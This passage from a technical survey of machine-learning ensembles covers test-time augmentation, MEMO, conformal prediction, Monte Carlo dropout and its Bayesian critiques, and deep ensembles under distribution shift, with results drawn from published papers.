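The winning ensembles in the ImageNet contest, where programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, were far smaller. An answer counted as wrong if the true class was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won in 2012 with seven neural networks and an error rate of 15.3%. One of their networks alone had an error rate of 18.2%, and an average of five had 16.4%. The other two had first trained on a larger collection of images. In 2015, Kaiming He and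 colleagues won with six networks and an error rate of 3.57%. Their best single network had an error rate of 4.49% on the validation images, below the 6.67% of the seven-network ensemble that won in 2014.

On Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, many winners used gradient-boosted trees. Of the 29 winning solutions published on the site's blog in 2015, 17 used XGBoost, according to its developers, Tianqi Chen and Carlos Guestrin. Eight of the 17 used only XGBoost, which itself trains an ensemble of trees, and most of the others combined it with neural networks. Winning teams reported that such combinations beat a well-tuned XGBoost model by only a small amount.

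Software has since made stacking much less work. The team behind the 107-result Netflix blend reported more than 2,000 hours of work. AutoGluon, an open-source program from Amazon, trains and stacks models automatically. In 2020, its developers reported that it outscored 99% of the human entrants in two Kaggle contests after four hours of training.

Ensembles were still ahead on tabular data in 2025, when Nick Erickson, Lennart Purucker and colleagues launched TabArena, a benchmark with 51 data sets. Gradient-boosted trees remained strong, but neural networks caught up when they had more training time and when several versions with different settings were combined. Models pretrained for tabular data did best on the smaller data sets. Ensembles that mixed different kinds of model outperformed the best individual methods. Some neural networks received too much weight in these mixtures because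 they had overfitted the validation data, a problem that out-of-sample predictions are supposed to prevent.

Large ensembles can still be worthwhile in practice, despite Netflix's decision. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has issued ensemble forecasts since 1992, and for most of that time it has run 50 altered forecasts alongside an unaltered one. The forecasts all simulate the atmosphere from slightly different starting conditions, so the centre needs a lot of computing but does not have to maintain 51 different methods. The spread among the forecasts is also useful, because users want to know how likely a storm is as well as the single best prediction. Netflix would have had to maintain many different methods, and it wanted only more accurate rating predictions.

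## Averaging over altered copies of an image, from 2012

Test-time augmentation makes an ensemble from one trained model, much as the European weather centre makes 51 forecasts from one simulation of the atmosphere. A program makes several altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. An image might be shifted slightly, mirrored or changed in contrast, none of which should change what it shows. For a language model, the copies can be different wordings of one prompt.

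### Ten patches from one photograph

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper on the winning ImageNet entry, used a simple version:

1. Scale and trim the photograph to 256 × 256 pixels.
2. Cut out five patches of 224 × 224 pixels, one from each corner and one from the centre.
3. Mirror each patch from left to right, which makes ten.
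4. Run the network on all ten and average the class probabilities.

The network had trained on random patches of the same size and their reflections, so all ten copies resembled its training images. Averaging reduced the top-five error, the share of test images whose true class was not among the network's five best guesses, from 18.3% to 17.0%. The share with a wrong first guess fell from 39.0% to 37.5%. The method required ten times the computation for each photograph, but no further training.

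Averaging reduces errors due to irrelevant details, such as where the edge of the picture falls. Suppose the probability of the right class varies between 0.3 and 0.8 as we shift the frame, with a mean of 0.6. One crop may give 0.3, but the average over many crops will be close to 0.6. But if nearly all the wolves in the training photographs stood in snow, the network may classify a husky in snow as a wolf in all ten patches. Averaging doesn't cancel this kind of error because all ten patches go through the same weights. Bagging can cancel some of the errors due to a particular training set because each tree trains on a different resample.

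The average can also be worse than the prediction for the unaltered image. Krogh and Vedelsby's identity guarantees only that the squared error of an average is no greater than the average squared error of its members, and altered copies are often harder to classify than the original. In *Greedy Policy Search* (2020), Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues tested a 110-layer network that classified 81.67% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images correctly. Averaging the predictions for five copies altered as heavily as the training images lowered accuracy to 79.89%, though averaging over 100 such copies raised it to 83.21%. Five copies altered more mildly, by random cropping and reflection, gave 82.80%.

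### When an alteration removes the evidence

Averaging can raise overall accuracy and still introduce many new mistakes. Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, made 30 copies of each ImageNet photograph by combining two reflections, five crops and three levels of zoom. For ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, averaging raised accuracy from 69.37% to 71.02%, but a little over a third of the predictions that changed went from right to wrong. The share of photographs that averaging newly got wrong must therefore be larger than the net gain of 1.65 percentage points.

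Many of the new mistakes came from crops that favour small or off-centre objects. A photograph labelled "palace" was classified as "dome", and in pictures that contain two objects, a crop can cut out the one that the label names. Zooming in also makes similar animals harder to tell apart. It hides differences in size, which partly distinguish leatherback turtles from terrapins, and a close-up of an Egyptian cat's fur resembles a tabby's.

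On a data set of 102 kinds of flower, averaging helped most with roses, whose petal texture is visible in almost any crop. It did most harm to bougainvilleas, probably because some crops cut off the white stamen that distinguishes them. Suppose the network gives bougainvillea a probability of 0.7 when the stamen is in the frame and 0.2 when it is not, with the rest going to another pink flower. If the stamen appears in only two of five crops, the average for bougainvillea is

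(2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.4

The ensemble picks the wrong flower, even though the network was right about the whole picture. A majority vote also fails, by three to two. Taking the highest probability that any crop gives each class fails too, because the wrong flower reaches 0.8. In the experiments, a rule like this last one was the most fragile. With a wider set of 128 alterations on ImageNet, it reduced the accuracy of the 50-layer network ResNet-50 from 75.53% to 71.99%, while plain averaging raised it to 75.87%.

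Shanmugam and colleagues proposed learning a weight for each alteration. They fitted the weights to labelled images by minimising cross-entropy, using either one weight per alteration or one for each pair of alteration and class. In the bougainvillea example, giving the three bad crops zero weight would bring the probability back to 0.7. But the weights are the same for every photograph, so this works only if the same crops usually miss the stamen.

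With the 30 standard copies, learned weights helped most on the flowers. MobileNetV2, a small network, had an accuracy of 90.28% on the original pictures, 90.47% with plain averaging and 92.62% with learned weights. Part of this gain may not come from the altered copies, because weights that differ by class also rescale the class scores, which could correct a biased classifier by itself. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, plain averaging was slightly better, at 76.91% compared with 76.75% for learned weights. However, the learned weights excluded the copies with the strongest zoom, which saves computation.

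Even a modest alteration to a medical image may blur important detail. According to *Does image resolution impact chest X-ray based fine-grained Tuberculosis-consistent lesion segmentation?* (2023), this loss can outweigh the benefit of averaging. The researchers therefore compared reflections, shifts of up to five pixels and rotations of up to five degrees, alone and in combination, before choosing which to use.

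### Choosing the alterations

Molchanov and colleagues automated this choice with greedy policy search. The method starts with about 1,000 candidate recipes, each a short series of alterations. It runs the network once with each recipe on a set of labelled images and stores the predictions. It then picks the recipe that scores best, adds the one that most improves the averaged prediction, and continues in the same way. The search needs no further runs of the network because it reuses the stored predictions.

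The search used calibrated log-likelihood, meaning log-likelihood after temperature scaling, as its score. Strong alterations make the averaged prediction less confident, so a search using ordinary log-likelihood can reject a good set of recipes for low confidence that a single temperature would correct. Accuracy is too noisy to guide the search well. For one network on CIFAR-100, searching by accuracy gave a final accuracy of 81.17%, compared with 81.89% for ordinary log-likelihood and 82.21% for calibrated log-likelihood.

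Greedy search still applies the same recipes to every image. *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation* (2020) instead adds a module that predicts, for each image, the network's loss after each possible alteration. The method then applies the alterations with the lowest predicted losses. In principle, such a module could reject different crops for different photographs of bougainvilleas, which fixed weights cannot do.

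### Uncertainty in medical images

Doctors often need to know which predictions to check. Disagreement among a model's predictions for altered copies of an image can indicate this with little computation. In 2018, Murat Seçkin Ayhan and Philipp Berens used this disagreement to estimate uncertainty in classifying photographs of the retina. In *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018), Wang, Li and colleagues extended the approach to segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, for example as tumour or healthy tissue.

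They treat a scan as one of many the machine could have taken of the same patient, each with a different position, orientation and noise. In each run, they draw a random transformation and random noise, undo them on the scan and apply the network. They then transform the predicted outline back to line up with the original scan. For a slice of a fetal brain scan, the rotation can be any angle, because the fetus may lie in any direction.

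Each pixel gets the label that most runs assign to it, and the entropy of the votes measures how uncertain that label is. If 12 of 20 runs label a pixel as tumour, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and if all 20 do, it is zero. The runs also show how much the estimated volume of a tumour varies. In tests on fetal brains and brain tumours, the method was more accurate than either a single prediction or repeated runs with random units of the network switched off. It also helped reduce confident mistakes.

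Wang and colleagues call this uncertainty aleatoric because it comes from how the scanner captured the image, but that label is doubtful. A network unaffected by rotation would give the same answer at every angle, even for a scan too blurred to interpret. Training on more rotated scans would also reduce the disagreement without improving the scan. The disagreement therefore measures the network's sensitivity to the chosen alterations, which depends partly on what the network has failed to learn.

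Corrections like temperature scaling work less well when labels are scarce or the data have shifted. Altered copies may still help with calibration under those conditions, and in 2023 Hekler, Brinker and Buettner proposed combining the two methods to address them.

### Damaged images and MEMO

Researchers often test image models under distribution shift on three variants of ImageNet. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of synthetic damage, including noise, blur and fog, at five strengths. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Scores on ImageNet-C are usually error rates relative to AlexNet, the 2012 network, so a score of 70 means about 70% of AlexNet's error rate, averaged over the kinds of damage.

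On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, Molchanov and colleagues found that averaging 20 random crops and reflections raised a ResNet-50's score from 68.7 to 70.1. The recipes from their search lowered it to 67.3, although the search had used only undamaged images. Part of the harm from cropping may be an artefact of the dataset, whose photographs are already trimmed to the centre, so further cropping removes more of the object. On damaged CIFAR-100 images, which keep their full frame, crops and reflections cut one network's error rate from 36.8% to 33.0%, and the recipes from the search cut it to 30.8%.

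Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, went further and used the altered copies to change the network itself. For each image, MEMO works as follows:

1. Make a batch of randomly altered copies and average the network's predictions for them.
2. Compute the entropy of the average.
3. Change all the network's weights by one small step in the direction that reduces this entropy.
4. Classify the original image with the changed network, and go back to the old weights before the next image.

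The method needs no labels. The entropy of the average prediction is the average entropy of the predictions for each copy plus their disagreement, so the step pushes the network towards predictions that are confident and consistent across copies.

The table compares plain averaging with MEMO. The ImageNet-C figures are relative scores, and the others are error rates in per cent. Lower is better for both.

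| Model | Test set | Original image only | Plain averaging | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 61.3 | 58.8 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-A | 100.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 |
| Robust vision transformer | ImageNet-C | 49.4 | 53.0 | 40.6 |
| Robust vision transformer | ImageNet-R | 52.3 | 49.0 | 43.8 |
| Robust vision transformer | ImageNet-A | 73.9 | 68.9 | 69.8 |

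Plain averaging improved predictions on renditions and difficult photographs but worsened them on synthetically damaged images, probably because the alterations further degraded images that were already poor. MEMO avoids some of this harm because it makes its final prediction from the original image.

However, much of MEMO's gain on ImageNet-C came from another adjustment. Many networks rescale their internal signals using averages recorded during training, and for these networks Zhang and colleagues also mixed in a little of the same statistics from the test image. On ResNet-50, this alone lowered the score from 76.7 to 71.4, which is 5.3 points of MEMO's 6.8-point gain. Consistency between copies also mattered less than confidence. When they minimised only the average entropy of the predictions for the copies and ignored disagreement, the transformer's score on ImageNet-C rose only slightly,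 from 40.6 to 41.2.

This reliance on confidence makes the probabilities harder to trust, because the step raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right. In preliminary tests where the changes accumulated from image to image, MEMO tended to end up predicting the same class for every image with maximal confidence. MEMO is also slower than plain averaging. With 64 copies, a ResNet-50 needed 0.97 seconds per image instead of 0.77, and with four copies it needed 0.10 instead of 0.06.

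### Smaller prediction sets

Test-time augmentation can also improve predictions when a model returns several possible answers. Conformal prediction gives a set of classes with a guarantee, such as a 95% probability that the set contains the true class. One simple version works like this:

1. Take 999 labelled images that the model did not train on. For each, add up the probabilities of the true class and of every class that the model ranks above it.
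2. Sort the 999 totals and use the 950th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new image, go down the ranking and include each class whose running total is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.95 and a model gives four classes probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.08 and 0.07, the running totals are 0.60, 0.85, 0.93 and 1.00, so the set contains the first three. The guarantee holds on average over images, not for each one, and requires the new images to come from the same source as the labelled ones.

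These sets can be too large to be useful, and they are sensitive to irrelevant changes. In *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction*, Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues (2025) report that, with a guarantee of 99%, mirroring ImageNet photographs changes the set's size for 75% of them. They used a fifth of the labelled images to learn weights for 12 alterations and the rest to set the threshold, because keeping the two groups separate preserves the guarantee.

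The average set for a ResNet-50 shrank from 37.8 classes to 31.2 at 99%, and from 5.6 to 4.9 at 95%. A plain average with only crops and reflections did almost as well at 99%, with 31.7 classes. The sets shrank mainly because averaging moved the true class up the ranking even when it stayed far from the top, for instance from 200th place to 100th. Only 3% of the sets that became smaller belonged to images whose top prediction went from wrong to right, so measuring accuracy alone would miss most of the benefit.

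The gains were less consistent on a data set of birds with only 2,827 images for fitting. On four kinds of damaged ImageNet photographs, the sets were again smaller than ordinary conformal sets and contained the true class as often. But the formal guarantee does not apply to such images, with or without averaging.

### Gains for stronger models

On ordinary photographs, averaging tends to help accurate models less. Molchanov and colleagues averaged 20 copies using their learned recipes and raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 79.21% to 80.93%, which removed 8% of its errors. For EfficientNet-B5, a stronger network, accuracy rose from 83.78% to 84.62%, which removed 5%. The reduction in conformal set size was no smaller for the stronger network in the 2025 experiments. At 99% coverage, the average set shrank by 17% for ResNet-50 and by 20% for the 152-layer version. But even the 152-layer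 version is only 78.3% accurate, so this is weak evidence about the best image models of 2025.

Using altered copies still reduced errors on difficult photographs after large-scale pretraining. Zhang and colleagues tested a 101-layer network that had first been trained on billions of Instagram images. Its error rate on ImageNet-A was 54.9% for the original photographs, 49.1% with plain averaging and 43.2% with MEMO. The same design trained without the Instagram images had an error rate of 90.0%, which fell to 83.2% with averaging and 84.3% with MEMO.

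In 2022, Manli Shu and colleagues adapted the idea to CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short text prompts that describe the classes. The adapted method makes 64 versions of the picture, keeps the 10% with the most confident predictions, and adjusts only the prompt to reduce the entropy of the average of those predictions. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 69.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and from 47.9% to 54.8% on ImageNet-A.

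## Monte Carlo dropout, from 2015

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network repeatedly, switching off a different random selection of units each time, whereas test-time augmentation changes the input and keeps the network fixed.

Dropout began as a training method, which Nitish Srivastava and colleagues described in 2014. Each unit in a network computes a number and passes it to the next layer. For every training example, dropout sets each unit's output to zero with some probability, the dropout rate, and training adjusts the weights using only the remaining units. Since any unit may be missing, units can't depend too heavily on particular others, which reduces overfitting. For prediction, practitioners normally turn dropout off and multiply the weights by the probability of keeping a unit, so that the inputs to the next layer have the same average size as in training.

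### Leaving dropout on

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to keep dropout on:

1. Train a network with dropout in the usual way.
2. For a new input, run the network T times, choosing the units to drop afresh each time.
3. Average the T outputs to get the prediction.
4. Use the spread of the outputs to judge how uncertain the prediction is.

If run t predicts the number ŷₜ, the formulas are

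mean = (1/T)·Σ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T)·Σ ŷₜ² − mean²

The first term of the variance, 1/τ, is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The last two terms together give the spread of the runs.

Suppose a network predicts how many days a patient will stay in hospital, and five runs give 4, 5, 5.5, 4.5 and 6. The mean is 5. The squares average 25.5, so the variance across runs is 25.5 − 25 = 0.5. If the noise variance is 0.22, the total variance is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.85 days. The range within two standard deviations of the mean is 3.3 to 6.7 days. For a classifier, the program averages class probabilities instead, and the entropy split treats each run as an ensemble member.

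The method needs no new training if the network was already trained with dropout, and you only have to store one set of weights. Prediction takes T times the computation, although the runs can be done in parallel.

### The Bayesian argument

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the network's possible weights, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior, which favours weights that fit the data. The ideal prediction averages the predictions from all possible weights in proportion to their posterior probability. Calculating that average exactly would take far too much computation for a neural network, so variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

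Gal and Ghahramani chose a family in which each weight matrix is a learned matrix with random columns set to zero. Drawing from such a distribution is the same as choosing which units to drop. To find the closest member, they minimise

(expected minus log-likelihood of the training data) + (distance from the approximation to the prior)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Estimating the first term with one random choice of units per example gives the ordinary training loss with dropout. The second term is approximately weight decay, a penalty on large weights that many networks already use. Gal and Ghahramani conclude that ordinary dropout training already performs approximate Bayesian inference, and that practitioners had been discarding the uncertainty information.

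This argument has several assumptions. The prior is Gaussian, with a length-scale l that controls how smooth the network's function should be. For numerical outputs, the noise variance is the same for every input. The user also chooses the dropout rate in advance. The noise is tied to the other settings by

τ = p·l² / (2Nλ)

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, N the number of training examples and λ the strength of the weight decay. With p = 0.9, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001, τ is 4.5, which gives the noise variance of 0.22 in the hospital example.

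### The original experiments

In the first experiment, networks were trained on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and then extrapolated beyond them. With dropout off, a five-layer network confidently predicted an implausible value far from the data. With dropout on, the prediction was no better, but predictions varied widely between runs. The plots used 1,000 runs, though ten gave a reasonable estimate. Farther from the data, the spread kept growing with one common type of unit and levelled off with another.

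They also rotated an image of a handwritten 1 in twelve steps and ran a digit classifier 100 times on each image. The classifier labelled the first five images as 1s, the next two as 5s and the last five as 7s. Its probabilities for the middle images varied enormously between runs. That variation would be a good reason to ask a person to label them.

The main numerical test compared Monte Carlo dropout with an earlier variational method and with probabilistic backpropagation, another approximate Bayesian method, on ten regression data sets. The table gives results for five of them, and lower values are better throughout.

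| Data set | Examples | RMSE, variational | RMSE, backpropagation | RMSE, dropout | Negative log-likelihood, backpropagation | Negative log-likelihood, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht resistance | 308 | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.63 | 1.55 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.57 | 2.46 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 7.19 | 5.67 | 5.23 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 2.97 | 2.89 |
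| Year of a song | 515,345 | 9.03 | 8.88 | 8.85 | 3.60 | 3.59 |

Dropout had the best negative log-likelihood on all ten data sets, but some of the gains were small. On Boston housing, its RMSE was 0.04 lower than backpropagation's, with standard errors of almost 0.2. The same network without dropout had an RMSE of 3.07 and a negative log-likelihood of 2.59, so it was already close to backpropagation. The dropout rates were only 5% or 0.5%, and at the lower rate, 78% of runs drop none of the network's 50 hidden units.

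The last experiment used dropout to guide exploration in a simulated world where an agent collected rewards. Before each action, the agent ran the network once with random units dropped and took the action that looked best. It reached an average reward above 1 within 25 batches of training, compared with 175 for an agent that sometimes acted at random. But it stopped improving after about 1,000 batches because dropout kept varying its choices.

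### A spread that ignores the amount of data

In 2016, Ian Osband argued that dropout measures aleatoric uncertainty, which he called "risk", when it should measure epistemic uncertainty, which he called simply "uncertainty". Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as data accumulate, but with a fixed dropout rate, the spread of predictions across runs may not shrink at all.

A very small network is enough to show this. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended Osband's own analysis of one. Suppose K units each contribute the same weight w to the output, and training keeps each unit with probability p. The average output is Kpw and its variance is Kp(1 − p)w². If the targets have a mean of ȳ, the expected squared error is lowest at

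w = ȳ / (1 + p(K − 1))

With ten units, a dropout rate of 10% and a target mean of 10, w is 1.10. The runs then average 9.9 with a standard deviation of 1.04. The calculation doesn't use the number of training examples, so the spread is the same after ten measurements as after ten million. If the measurements have a standard deviation of 2, the standard error of their mean falls from 0.2 after 100 measurements to 0.002 after a million.

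The spread is also proportional to the target. If these targets are temperatures in degrees Celsius, converting them to kelvin raises the standard deviation from 1.04 to 29.5, even though the evidence is the same. Real networks usually avoid this by rescaling their targets and adding a constant, called a bias, that dropout never removes. But in the small network, a bias would fit the mean by itself, w would fall to zero, and the spread would be zero even after one example.

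Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove a more general version in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, for any network with a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights. Training minimises an average loss, and copying every example a thousand times does not change that average, so the trained weights and the spread stay the same too. In Gal and Ghahramani's formula, the weight decay should weaken as N grows, and the proof leaves this out. However, the small network has no weight decay, and its spread still does not shrink.

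### Learning the dropout rate

Defenders reply that the dropout rate should fall as data accumulate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis, works this out for linear regression. Dropping units makes the predictions noisier, which adds a penalty for every training example. The distance to the prior includes a term that favours random dropping, but that term does not depend on the number of examples. In the small network above, a 10% rate adds 1.10 to the squared error for each example, and a 1% rate adds 0.10. With enough data, the best rate is zero, so the spread disappears.

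Testing many dropout rates takes a lot of computation for a large network, and is impractical for an agent that keeps collecting data. In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) therefore had the network learn the rate during training. Training adjusts weights by following derivatives, but a unit that is either on or off has no useful derivative with respect to the dropout rate. Their method replaces this on-or-off choice with a random number that is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so each layer can learn its own rate. They accept that holding the rate fixed is a "degeneracy" when the aim is to represent uncertainty.

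They tested the method on points scattered around a straight line with a noise standard deviation of 1. As the data grew from 10 examples to 10,000, the learned dropout rates fell from about 50% to between 20% and 40%, and the spread of the runs also fell. This answers the objection in principle, but the spread fell slowly. In the thesis version of the experiment, the standard deviation of the runs was still above 0.5 with 10,000 examples. A straight-line regression on that much data has a standard error of about 0.01. The network was not restricted to straight lines, so its uncertainty should be larger than that, but probably not 50 times larger.

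Osband and colleagues acknowledge that learned dropout rates improve the approximation, but point out that nothing guarantees how fast it improves or how close it comes to the exact answer. The thesis also reports mixed results from choosing rates by the Bayesian objective. In one setting, a rate of 50% scored better on the objective than no dropout, although the network without dropout predicted the test data better.

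### Whether the method is Bayesian

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a flaw in the derivation that Ghahramani had helped to write. Under the dropout approximation, a weight might be exactly 0.7 with probability 0.9 and exactly 0 otherwise. A Gaussian prior gives every exact value a probability of zero, so the KL divergence between the approximation and the prior is undefined and cannot be minimised.

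The original derivation avoided this by replacing each exact value with a very narrow bell curve. Hron and colleagues prove that the divergence grows without limit as the curves narrow, but that subtracting a suitable constant leaves a finite quantity. The constant does not depend on the learned weights, so the training procedure stays the same. However, the finite quantity is no longer a true measure of distance, and it may be a poor guide to settings such as the prior's length-scale. They suggest that this is why practitioners have to choose those settings by testing on held-out data.

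Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to dropout's approximation of the posterior. They fitted a model with ten weights to data generated by a model of the same form. Dropout can produce only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the fitted model, one for each choice of weights to drop. None matched the true model, so the approximation gave the true model zero probability. The approximation also always has many separate peaks, even when the exact posterior has only one.

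The zero probability is less serious than it sounds, because any finite ensemble of separately trained networks would almost certainly fail the same test. A bigger problem is that the 1,024 versions all use the same fitted weights with some set to zero, so the data have little influence on where the versions lie. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another interpretation, in which every weight has an on/off switch. Training finds a single best value for each weight, but prediction sets the switches at random with their original probabilities, as if the data contained no information about which should be on.

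### Why the runs resemble one another

Unlike bagged trees, the members of a dropout ensemble are not trained separately, and they share the same weights. A network with 1,000 units that can be dropped has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible selections of active units, so almost none of the selections used for prediction occurred in training. The untrained selections work only because they share weights with the trained ones. With a 10% dropout rate, on average 90% of the units active in one run are also active in any other. If the network has learned to recognise wolves by snow, most runs will probably mistake a husky in snow for a wolf.

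In a network whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, averaging over all possible selections gives exactly the same prediction as the ordinary network with scaled weights, so the extra runs don't improve accuracy. Averaging can improve accuracy in nonlinear networks, and Gal and Ghahramani did see an improvement.

A higher dropout rate makes the runs differ more but makes each run less accurate. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019) reports that 10% was the best rate for networks trained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, even 10% did badly with an 18-layer network, and the researchers used 5%. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found the choice much less critical on three smaller image tasks, where rates of 20% to 30% generally worked well. The results may differ partly because the papers measured different things. The 2022 paper scored how well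 the uncertainty estimates ranked inputs, and the ranking stays the same even if the spread is twice as large as it should be for every input.

### Use in 2026

Monte Carlo dropout remains popular because it is easy to add to an existing design. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) uses it to classify spectra, with a dropout rate of 12.5% chosen because accuracy peaked at rates between 8% and 18%. The most accurate rate may not give the right amount of spread between predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) uses 25 dropout layers that each learn their own rate, which avoids choosing rates by hand, and runs the model 50 times for each simulated crash.

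*UAT-LITE* (2026) applies the method to pretrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with dropout rates that vary from 10% to 30% across parts of the network. To save computation, *FoMo X* (2026) trains a small extra output to predict the spread in a single run instead of repeated runs.

The evidence on transformers is discouraging but limited. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned 19 transformers to judge whether answers and story continuations were correct, then ran each 100 times with a 10% dropout rate. Ten of the 19 were less accurate than with dropout off. The worst affected, a model already specialised in answering questions, fell from 73.5% to 49.7%, no better than chance on this task.

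However, they scored each run separately and then averaged the scores, so they measured the accuracy of a typical member, not of the ensemble. They also used only 200 test items. Raising the dropout rate to 60% lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on factual questions but by only one on story continuations. They attribute this gap to a difference between memory and reasoning. A simpler explanation is that many models were already close to guessing on the continuations and had little accuracy to lose. The largest model had 355 million parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger language models in use in 2026.

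## Deep ensembles and distribution shift, from 2016

All the runs in Monte Carlo dropout use one set of trained weights, which limits how much their predictions can differ. A deep ensemble removes this limit by separately training several networks of the same design and averaging their predictions. Competition teams had long done this to gain accuracy. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) tested whether deep ensembles also give probabilities that people can trust.

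### The recipe

1. Have each network output a probability distribution, and train it with a loss that is lowest in expectation when that distribution is the true one.
2. Start M networks from different random weights, and train each on the whole training set in its own random order. The recommended M is 5.
3. Optionally, add adversarial training. For each example, make a copy that differs slightly in the direction that raises the network's loss, and train on both.
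4. Average the predicted probabilities.

Ordinary classifiers already satisfy the first step, because cross-entropy is such a loss. Networks that predict numbers usually minimise squared error and give no indication of their uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had them output a mean μ and a variance σ² for each input, and minimise

½·ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²)

where y is the true value. If the prediction is off by 2, the loss is 2.00 with σ = 1, 1.19 with σ = 2 and 1.51 with σ = 4, so the network does best when σ matches the typical size of its errors. The ensemble's variance also includes the spread of the members' means. If two networks predict hospital stays of 4 and 6 days, each with a variance of 1, the ensemble predicts 5 days with a variance of 2.

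Unlike bagging, deep ensembles train every network on all the data. Breiman needed resampling because a standard tree-growing algorithm always returns the same tree from the same data. A neural network ends up with different weights after each random start, so the members of an ensemble differ even without resampling. Each resample also contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and large networks usually do better with more data. Bagging made the results worse in these experiments, and Stefan Lee and colleagues had already found in 2015 that it reduced accuracy.

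On ImageNet, both accuracy and negative log-likelihood improved with every added network:

| Networks | Wrong first guess (%) | True class not in top five (%) | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2 | 6.1 | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 5.3 | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1 | 4.6 | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7 | 4.4 | 0.789 |

The last column is close to the 1/M pattern of the variance formula. The second network removed 0.092, which under that pattern is half of what averaging can ever remove. Five networks should then remove 0.147 and ten should remove 0.166. The actual reductions were 0.150 and 0.170.

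Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also ran ensembles of five networks on the ten regression data sets that Gal and Ghahramani had used for dropout. The ensembles had a better negative log-likelihood on eight of them but a worse RMSE on eight, though many of the differences were within the margin of error. On the yacht data, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 1.18, compared with 1.55 for dropout, but its RMSE was 1.58, compared with 1.11. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the higher RMSE to training on likelihood instead of squared error. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the dropout networks assumed equal noise for every input, while the ensemble's networks learned a variance for each.

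They also tested inputs from outside the known classes by having networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, classify images of letters. No digit is correct, so the ideal prediction spreads its probability widely. As they added networks, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions rose much faster than dropout's did as they added runs. Dropout still classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble's networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

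### Seven methods on shifted data

Letters are an extreme case. More often, the classes stay the same but the inputs change, as with a new camera or a new season. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared methods on several kinds of data with increasing amounts of shift:

- For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet, with 16 kinds of damage at five strengths.
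- For text, they trained on posts from ten newsgroups and tested on posts from ten others and on unrelated sentences.
- For online advertising, they predicted clicks from 37 million records and replaced a growing share of the categorical entries with random ones.

The methods were a single network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of ten networks, variational inference with a separate distribution for each weight, and dropout and variational inference applied only to the last layer. The table gives expected calibration error in per cent for four of these methods. The medians and upper quartiles are taken over all the shifted versions of each data set, so the upper quartile reflects the more harmful shifts.

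| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Ad clicks, median | Ad clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

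Every method's accuracy and calibration got worse as the shift grew. Good calibration on familiar data did not ensure good calibration on shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and mildly damaged photographs, but its calibration error rose steeply with heavier damage, and on the advertising data it was worse than no correction.

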